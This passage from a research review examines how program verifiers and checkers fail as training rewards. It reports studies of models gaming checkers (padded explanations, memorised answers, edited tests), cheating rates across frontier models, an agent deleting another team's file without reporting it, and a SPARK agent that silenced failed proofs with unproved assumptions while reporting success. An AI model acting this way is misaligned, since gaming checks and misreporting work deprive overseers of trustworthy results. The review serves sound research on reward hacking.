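| Random errors on 5% of features | 4% | 0.82 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 31% | 0.64 |
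| Similar features lumped together | 3% | 0.84, 0.81 |
| One access rule missing | 4% for the most influential rule | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Language model as judge | 9%, in a separate audit | 0.87 |

In the first run with the "enough features" checker, the checker's own score reached 0.94 on unfamiliar rules while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The model had learned to pad its answers, and the number of features it named rose from 6.0 to 7.5. The checker that ignored reasons gave nearly every attempt full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

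Checkers that overrate answers did about 2.3 times as much harm as checkers that underrate them, for the same rate of wrong preferences. This fits the view that wrong proofs are worse than false alarms. The size of the harm is much less certain. When the team rebuilt the experiment with different software, the "enough features" checker lowered the true score by 0.02 to 0.10 points compared with exact training, against about 0.22 in the original runs. The team could not explain the difference. The score was lower in all ten new runs, but clearly so in only seven. One model lost almost nothing until the team gave it a better start, and then it lost 0.09 points, so a model may need some competence before it can exploit a checker.

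The "enough features" checker resembles a weak specification, so the result should also apply to program verifiers. The models that learned to write empty Dafny specifications behaved similarly.

The checker with a missing rule is closer to a modelling gap, because it represents the system incorrectly. It did no measurable harm, which Arunkumar and colleagues attribute to the fact that it still ranked most explanations correctly. This result may not extend to program verifiers. The task in this experiment fixes the request, so the model can't choose requests that the missing rule would have decided, whereas a model that writes programs chooses its own constructs and can keep choosing the ones that the verifier misjudges.

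### A rule or a list of answers

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of toy trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and asked for a rule that separates them. A good rule might be that a train with a red car goes east. A checker that looks only at outputs tests whether the rule gives the right direction for each of the given trains, so it also accepts a "rule" that lists the eastbound trains by name.

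The team's second checker consistently renames the trains and cars, then applies the model's original rule. The red-car rule still works, but the list fails because the old names no longer exist. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut.

On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 nano took 368 shortcuts, Olmo 3.1 32B took 13 and GPT-5 took 4. GPT-5 mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 83 at high effort. Shortcuts were concentrated in the harder tasks. Eight models trained without reinforcement learning on program-checked rewards took none, though the team had to assume how OpenAI's models were trained. This kind of reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to shortcuts, since Olmo 3 32B had it and took none. Olmo 3.1 had a longer version of it.

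To test whether the checker caused the shortcuts, the team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, changing only the checker. With the outputs-only checker, the scores from both checks rose together until about step 250. Then the outputs-only score kept rising while the other score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the checker caused the shortcuts, although it comes from a single pair of runs.

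The outputs-only checker resembles a verifier that proves assertions about fixed inputs, as in the published PyVeritas examples. A program that stored the expected answers would satisfy those assertions. A postcondition that covers every allowed input rules this out, so this particular shortcut shouldn't work on a Dafny task with a full specification.

Renaming worked here because the shortcut relied on names, but it won't repair most defects in a program verifier. ESBMC would still miss the lost update in its shared-counter example if somebody renamed every variable. The timing of the shortcuts matters more for verifiers, because anyone who had stopped training at step 200 would have seen no sign of a problem.

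### A test that the model can edit

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task based on a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model gets two Python files, one for its answer and one containing the test, and can change both. The training reward depends on whether the test passes. The true reward, which the model never receives, depends on whether the answer solves the original problem.

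The team trained eight models directly on the test's verdict. Only two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the game. In a second experiment, the models first learned from 15,599 worked examples by OpenAI's o4-mini. The team kept only examples that passed the test, but o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of them.

This small share had a large effect on some models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat in the first experiment, cheated on 96% of the problems after reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B still almost never cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. When the team removed the cheating examples before training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems, more than under any other countermeasure the team tried.

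The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming exercises, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that relied on cheating rose from 3% to 38%. Instead of altering the test, the model now wrote code that handled only the visible test cases. A language model identified the cheating solutions, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to good.

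*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same task with example solutions, 10% of which cheat. A model rewarded only by the test quickly learned to cheat. Adding a second reward, learned from the examples, brought accuracy close to that of a model trained on the true reward, with very little cheating.

A program verifier normally runs where the model can't edit it, so the nearest equivalent to the cheating in Countdown-Code is changing the specification. The audit by Ma and colleagues detects such changes, and comparing the files would catch the cheating in Countdown-Code just as easily. That cheating is therefore a poor guide to what happens with an audited verifier.

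The result about training data is more worrying. In the worked example with a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong programs, 0.9% of the accepted programs were wrong, which is close to the 1.2% here. But the cheating examples in Countdown-Code all taught a similar, easily recognised move. Wrongly proved programs might have nothing in common except that the verifier accepted them, so a model would have no single habit to learn from them. If one defect in the verifier let them all through, the two cases would be much more alike.

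### Planted bugs and quick searches

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* tests checkers directly, without a language model. It generates wrong answers and gives each one to a checker with planted bugs and to a stricter version. The faulty checkers accepted 83% of wrong answers in mathematics, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the stricter versions accepted none of the same cases.

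For the code checker, the rate fell from 55% to 26% once printed text no longer counted as a correct result, and adding hidden tests brought it to zero. In all 100 trials, a simple search that had access only to the reward found an exploit in the mathematics and tool-call checkers within four tries.

That speed is unlikely to carry over to program verifiers, because the search picked from a fixed set of answer templates and the bugs affected a large share of the answers it could try. Losavio and colleagues found no wrong proofs in their far larger test of Boogie. Generating difficult inputs before training is still useful for a program verifier, but researchers need another way to determine the right verdict, because nobody has a strict version of Dafny to compare with the ordinary one.

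### How often current agents cheat

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews evidence on current models for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one coding benchmark. The company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at software repair tasks. The reviewing model judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successful attempts.

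Two studies in the review found that more capable models generally cheat more often, though each found an exception in one developer's models. A third study found the opposite. Rogero sees a clearer pattern in how models cheat. Their methods have become more sophisticated, and agents often look for another way to cheat when someone blocks the first.

The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. The rates for the bottom two models and the two Claude models come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

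| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a checker. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

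The spread of almost 80 to 1 suggests that a model's training matters a great deal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came to a similar view after testing models on hacking tasks with fixed rules. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend by capability. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

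Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but does not reliably prevent it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on security tasks and found that the strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under them.

These rates mostly concern actions that a reviewer could recognise as cheating. A wrong proof can also come from an honest attempt that uses a construct the verifier misjudges, and training would still reward that attempt. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate is therefore weak evidence that training would not lead a similar model to rely on a verifier's errors. A high rate, however, suggests that a model would look for those errors.

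### Why models might learn to exploit a verifier's gaps

In the experiments where models learned to exploit the checker, padding an explanation, listing the trains and altering the test each earned reward almost regardless of the problem. A defect in a program verifier can also be exploited across many tasks, because the same tool judges them all.

Such a habit could become more common even if it was very rare at first, because common training methods give a lot of weight to a lone success on a hard task. The shortcuts with the toy trains also appeared mainly on hard tasks.

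Agents that work together could find a gap in a checker faster, because only one of them has to discover it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated without having seen another agent do it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected it. Agents that share verified code could spread a wrong proof in the same way, perhaps without any of them recognising that it is wrong.

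### Why the gaps may be too rare or too costly

The best evidence on this side comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), which studies errors that nobody planted. MBPP, a widely used set of Python exercises, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them every time. The tests therefore resemble a deterministic verifier more closely than a checker with random errors does. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks, using either these tests or a set of about 105 other tests per task as the reward, with five runs of 400 steps for each.

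The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on new tasks, the model trained on the better tests scored only 0.2 points higher than the one trained on the weak tests, and the study's statistical bound puts the true difference below 0.75 points. The share of wrong programs among the rewarded ones did not grow during training. Untrained models already made the same mistakes, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the model to make them more often. Experiments with two other small models gave similar results, and in one of them the share of wrong programs fell.

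About half of the wrongly rewarded programs in the main experiment contained real bugs, so disagreements between the two sets of tests don't fully explain the result. Each weakness belonged to a single task, which probably explains the lack of growth. A bug that gets past the three tests for one exercise doesn't help on the next, so the model had no general habit to learn. The runs may also have been too short or the models too small, since the toy-train shortcuts took about 250 steps to appear in a much larger model.

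Besides how rare a verifier's gap is, it matters how much a model can gain by exploiting it, which is little if the model can already write correct, provable programs. The model that Ma and colleagues trained could earn no further reward by exploiting Nagini on SWE-Proof, where its score was already perfect. It would gain more from a shortcut on the Nagini version of HumanEval, where it often failed. Most of the models in Countdown-Code's first experiment also improved honestly, even though an easy way to cheat was available from the start.

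The argument from rarity is convincing for solver defects, which usually take an unusual formula to trigger. It is weaker for Python verifiers that accept a construct but model it wrongly. ESBMC's list of silent failures includes dictionary comprehensions and reading the clock, which appear in ordinary programs. A wrong model of the clock would help an AI get faulty code accepted only on tasks that depend on time, but a gap that makes the verifier skip part of a program could help on almost any task. Tools such as VeriPy leave fewer such errors to exploit because they reject what they can't model.

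A more direct test, which none of these experiments ran, would be to plant a known soundness defect in a program verifier, train a model on its verdicts and vary how often ordinary programs trigger the defect. This would show how often that has to happen before a model learns to exploit the defect, and whether the model also exploits it on tasks it could have solved with correct code.

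## AI-written code that passed a verifier and was then examined

Experiments on small tasks can measure a checker's errors exactly, but they don't show which faults survive in software that people want to use. Four published examinations provide some evidence about those faults. In each, AI systems wrote code, a formal tool accepted it, and someone then examined it by other means, such as tests, trials against other software or a close reading of the specifications.

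### Security software in SPARK

SPARK is a restricted form of the programming language Ada, intended for software that must not fail. Its verifier, GNATprove, sends proof obligations to several SMT solvers. Tobias Philipp of the German company secunet had AI agents write cryptographic algorithms, network protocols and a chat client in SPARK. Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge* reports a total of 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 obligations, all proved. The agents wrote all of the code except a 1,800-line hash map.

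The agents proved that the code computes the right result for the SHA hash functions, the AES cipher and one key exchange method. For the network protocols and the algorithms meant to resist quantum computers, they proved only that the code never fails at run time, for example through an overflow or an out-of-bounds array access.

Two serious defects turned up in code that GNATprove had fully verified. One was in FrodoKEM, a quantum-resistant method for agreeing on a secret key. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the size determines how many message bits its encoder packs into each number in a list. The agent's code always packed two, which is right only for the smallest size, so it passed the official test examples for that size but failed those for the larger ones. GNATprove did not detect the defect because nobody had specified what the encoder should compute, and packing too few bits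 causes no run-time error. Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification, although the specification was actually missing.

The other defect was in the agent's code for SSH, the protocol for secure remote logins. SSH derives its encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. GNATprove proved all 1,190 obligations for this module. The opening handshake also succeeded, because it doesn't use the derived keys. The fault appeared with the first encrypted packet in a trial against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Testing the agent's program against itself would have missed the fault, because both copies would have made the same swap.

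A stronger proof might not have helped, because the agents wrote the specifications as well as the code. An agent that misreads a standard can put the same mistake into both. Philipp suggests human review, and also suggests that standards bodies publish specifications that a verifier can read.

Two other problems came from how an agent handled failed proofs. While working on ML-KEM, another quantum-resistant algorithm, it could not prove some obligations, so it added unproved assumptions and reported success. A human reviewer noticed the assumptions. After Philipp forbade them in the agent's instructions, the agent exempted many parts of the code from proof instead. Exemptions can't be banned entirely, because code that handles network connections needs them. GNATprove doesn't examine exempt code and assumes it meets its stated contract, so human reviewers also have to check the boundary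 between exempt and proved code.

### Python repairs with a separate proved program

Philipp's proofs are about the source code that people compile and run. SWE-Proof, the benchmark used in the training experiments with Nagini, pairs each repair of a Python project with a simpler program that Nagini can check. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) explain in *SWE-PROOF* how they built these pairs.

The tasks came from 500 bug reports in 12 Python projects, each with a known correct fix. For each report, AI agents wrote a specification of the corrected behaviour and at least two programs for Nagini to check. One program does what the fix does and has to verify, and another still contains the bug and has to fail. Many fixes call functions that they don't change. When Nagini could not express such a function, the agents described it with unproved assumptions. They used 264 of these across 137 tasks.

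Programs for Nagini are also ordinary Python, so the team tested these pairs by running them. Where a comparison was possible, it ran the programs and the project's repaired functions on at least 100,000 generated inputs and compared the results. It also called the unchanged functions and looked for results that contradicted the assumptions. The team sent a task back for revision whenever it found a disagreement, and no disagreements remained in the released version.

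An agent that solves a task has to build its own pair, which gets much less testing. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 received only the bug report and the project's code. It had to write a specification, a program that Nagini could verify against it, and a patch for the project. Only if the patch passed the project's hidden tests did three AI judges compare it with the program.

In one run, the model produced a verified program for 498 of the 500 tasks, but 69 of those patches (14%) failed the hidden tests. Over four runs, the failure rate ranged from 14% to 17%. When the same model wrote no specification or proof, about 15% of its patches failed, so a "verified" verdict was almost no evidence that a patch worked.

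### Three outcomes described as two

One of the 69 failures concerned Django, a framework for building websites. When a user entered an impossible date in a form, Django handled Python's rejection correctly, but it crashed when a number in the date was too large for Python to process.

| Python's response | Agent's specification | Agent's patch returns | Django's own fix returns |
|---|---|---|---|
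| Accepts the numbers | Accepted | The formatted date | The formatted date |
| Rejects an impossible date | Rejected | The numbers as entered | The numbers as entered |
| Fails because a number is too large | Rejected | The numbers as entered | 0-0-0 |

The agent's specification covered only which numbers are accepted or rejected, not the text that the form receives. Both patches satisfy it, so Nagini was right to verify the agent's program. But Django's tests require the text "0-0-0", which the form then reports as invalid. The agent's patch instead passes on whatever the user typed, such as a year with 16 digits. The agent had printed this result while testing its patch, but treated the absence of a crash as success.

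In a separate run, the agent had to write only a specification and a small program that satisfied it. This time it described all three outcomes of the date function but again merged two of them in the postcondition. Nagini first rejected what the agent wrote because of a misplaced bracket, then accepted it once the agent moved the bracket. Three AI judges then unanimously rejected the specification because it did not determine what text the function must return.

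Ma and colleagues also had AI judges audit all 2,000 specifications from the four runs without seeing the patches or the test results. The judges rejected 64%, mostly because a specification covered only part of what the bug report required. Patches failed the tests 2% of the time when their specification passed the audit and 22% of the time when it did not.

The audit predicted failures far better than Nagini's verdict did. Some of the difference may arise because harder tasks make both the specification and the patch more likely to be wrong. Using the audit to decide which patches to accept would also have excluded 58% of the patches that worked, because it rejected their specifications.

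### What a correct specification adds

The next table shows how often the model's patches passed the hidden tests with different kinds of help. The larger tasks come from a second collection, SWE-bench Pro.

| What the agent received | 500 main tasks | 242 larger tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 85.0% | 61.2% |
| Instructions to write and verify its own specification | 85.6% | 50.8% |
| Names of the functions and files to change | 88.2% | 61.2% |
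| The benchmark's specification | 96.2% | 55.8% |

A correct specification clearly helped on the main tasks. Part of the gain came from the specification showing which functions to change. The size of the remaining gain is uncertain because the paper's main results give 88.2% for an agent told only which functions to change, while its four repeated runs of the same setting give 91.4% to 93.0%.

On the larger tasks, even a correct specification made the results worse. Ma and colleagues suggest that it led the agent to focus on one part of a change that affected several files. They could not build a useful specification for 22 of the 266 larger tasks they considered. Most of the fixes for those 22 tasks only renamed or moved code, so a specification about computed values could not distinguish the old version from the new one.

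The hidden tests also miss faults, so the 14% is probably too low. In one run, the agent wrote its specifications in structured English instead of a formal language. An AI auditor then searched for inputs that the patches handled incorrectly, and found confirmed errors in 122 of the 421 patches that had passed every test.

### A verified compression program and the runtime beneath it

The compression program lean-zip led to a dispute about how much of a program a proof has to cover before people can call the program verified. One of its main theorems in Lean is, in simplified form:

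```
decompress(compress(data, level)) = data    for all data under 1 gigabyte
```

This guarantees that compressing a file with lean-zip and unpacking it again loses no data. It does not cover damaged files or files from other programs. Taken alone, it would also hold for a program that returns its input unchanged, but the project has further proofs about the steps of the compression method.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent tested the program. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up because it knew the code was verified. For about 19 hours, the agent ran 16 fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of altered inputs. It also wrote 48 hostile files by hand, modelled on known attacks against older compression software.

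The memory error was in Lean's runtime, in a function that reserves memory. For an extremely large request, the size calculation overflowed. The runtime then reserved a tiny block and could read far more data into it than it could hold. Every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026 had this error. The crash in lean-zip happened because its archive reader used the size stated in a file without checking it and tried to reserve that much memory. The standard unzip program first compares the stated size with the actual file.

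Programmers who discussed these findings disagreed about whether they counted against the proof. Critics of the article objected that its title implied Lean had accepted a false proof, which it had not. Repairing the runtime and verifying the archive reader would remove both faults without changing the existing theorems. The critics added that nobody would call a fault in Java's runtime a bug in every Java program. The article's defenders replied that people run the whole program. Someone who loses money through a memory error gains nothing from learning that it was in the runtime, especially if the developers advertised the software as free of bugs.

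The critics are right that Lean's verdict was correct for the code and property it covered, but the finished program also depends, as the defenders say, on the rest of the trusted base and on parts that nobody had specified. The distinction matters to anyone who uses verdicts as a reward, because a wrong verdict would cast doubt on every program the verifier had accepted, whereas these faults only require repairs to the runtime and more proofs about lean-zip.

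A runtime error could in principle also interfere with proof checking, because much of Lean is written in Lean. One protection is to recheck a proof with an independent kernel such as nanoda, which is written in Rust, according to slides by Lean (2026).

### Success rates and weak specifications in the vericoding benchmark

The 2025 vericoding benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues covers far more programs than the other examinations. Nine language models tried thousands of tasks in three languages. They usually had five attempts at each task and received the error messages from failed attempts.

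| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The benchmark's headline figures, in the last column, are based on up to 45 attempts on most tasks. The Lean figures exclude one large collection because its specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions.

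The models filled in gaps in a fixed file, so they could not rewrite the specification. A script searched their text for unproved assumptions and other known ways to avoid a proof. The team read five randomly chosen successes for each combination of language and source, and found no cheating that the script had missed.

The specifications were a bigger problem. In that sample, about 9% were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Some models submitted trivial programs that satisfied a weak specification. For about a quarter of the accepted programs, the verifier therefore proved something other than what was intended. In SV-COMP, by comparison, 0.03% of UAutomizer's "correct" verdicts were wrong. The tools and programs differ, but the gap is so large that specifications were very likely the main source of error here.

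Weak specifications may also be more common among successes than in the benchmark as a whole, because they are easier to satisfy. Their share among successes is the one that matters for a training filter.

Success rates have risen since then. On DafnyBench, one of the benchmark's sources, the training experiments with partial credit reached 93.5%. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, a post on an Ada forum, reports that a model with 30 billion parameters solved 25 of 26 tasks on a desktop computer. The tasks are translations from the Dafny set, and 26 are too few to compare languages. The post's testing program rejects submissions that contain assumptions or code exempted from proof. It also rejects those for which GNATprove performed no checks, because the post's writer had once counted such a run as a success.

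### Specifications written by models and by experts

People write weak specifications too. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) introduces a score that tests whether a specification and its code are equivalent. A specification fails if it permits behaviour that the code doesn't have. The team applied the score to 50 Dafny programs written by experts. An earlier review had found that 10% of them lacked a correct specification, and the team used the score to find nine more programs with an ambiguous specification or faulty code. One specification, for example, did not require an array to keep its length.

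The team then scored three existing benchmarks, and between 43% and 76% of their entries passed. DafnyBench had the lowest pass rate, so the 93.5% success rate on its tasks may include many programs with incomplete guarantees. But a specification can fail the scoring without being bad. For example, a specification for a search may deliberately allow any matching position, while the code always returns the first. DafnyBench was also not designed to have complete specifications.

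*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) examines specifications that language models wrote for VeriFast, a verifier for C and other languages that tracks which parts of memory a function may use. The study tested ten models and eight kinds of prompt on 303 functions. The researchers also classified by hand the errors in 354 model-written versions that VeriFast rejected. These errors help show where models struggle, but a specification that is too weak tends to pass, so it would not appear among the rejections.

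### Which kinds of fault survived

Verified code can be wrong because of a defect in the verifier, a modelling gap, a weak specification, an unproved assumption or code that the proof doesn't cover. The examinations describe seven individual faults in enough detail to assign each to one of these causes.

| Fault | Reason | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM encoder works for only one size | Weak specification | Official test examples |
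| SSH key derivation swaps two values | Weak specification | Trial against OpenSSH |
| Django patch returns the wrong text | Weak specification | Hidden tests |
| Agent silences failed ML-KEM obligations | Unproved assumption | Human review |
| Agent exempts SPARK code from proof | Code outside the proof | Human review |
| Lean's runtime reserves too little memory | Code outside the proof | Fuzzing |
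| lean-zip's archive reader crashes | Code outside the proof | Fuzzing |

None of the seven was a modelling gap or an error in the verifier itself. If Lean's runtime counts as part of the verifier, one was a verifier error, but it did not produce a wrong verdict. The Lean kernel bug of July 2026, which Openwall (2026) also records, did produce a wrong verdict, but it was found through a false mathematical proof, not by examining working software.

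Weak specifications also explain most of the failures that nobody described individually. Across the four SWE-Proof runs, the audit covered the specifications behind 296 patches that failed the tests, and it rejected 281 of those specifications. The cause of the other 15 failures is unclear. The judges compared a patch with the proved program only after the patch had passed the tests, so some of these 15 may have differed from the program that was proved. Nagini may also have given a wrong verdict.

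Unproved assumptions mattered less in those runs. The judges objected to the assumptions in about 7.5% of the 2,000 specifications, because the assumptions either were false or described behaviour that the fix was supposed to introduce. Such assumptions were about as common with patches that failed as with patches that worked.

None of the seven faults was a verifier error, but that is weak evidence that such errors are rare. Even if the seven were a random sample, the result would be compatible with verifier errors causing up to about 35% of all faults. The sample is also far from random, because most of the methods used were much better at finding other kinds of fault. Official test examples and trials against other software reveal departures from a standard, and fuzzing, as used on lean-zip, reveals crashes and memory errors. An examiner has to compare a program with its own specification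 to find a wrong proof. Philipp's test examples for SHA and AES came close to doing this, because those modules had full specifications, and the tests gave no sign of a wrong proof.

The team that built SWE-Proof wrote correct and faulty programs for each task, labelled them with the verdict they should receive, and compared them with the specification. If Nagini accepted a program labelled as faulty, the team treated the specification as too weak and revised it. All 23,482 labelled programs, spread over three verifiers, now get the expected verdict. However, the team would usually have mistaken a verifier's error for a flaw in the specification, so a wrong proof might have led only to a stricter specification.

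Ma and colleagues also altered single operations in the benchmark's own programs, and Nagini still verified 177 of the 8,973 altered versions. They attribute these passes to details that the specifications leave open. That is plausible, although an altered program would also pass if Nagini had accepted a wrong proof.

Published cases are also biased toward surprising or instructive faults, and they can include only faults that someone has found. Philipp's SSH defect was found because OpenSSH exists and was easy to test against. A similar mistake could remain undetected in a program with no independent counterpart.

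As far as the accounts show, the models that wrote the code in these examinations had also not been trained on the verdicts of the verifier that checked it, so they had little opportunity to learn which faulty programs the verifier accepts.
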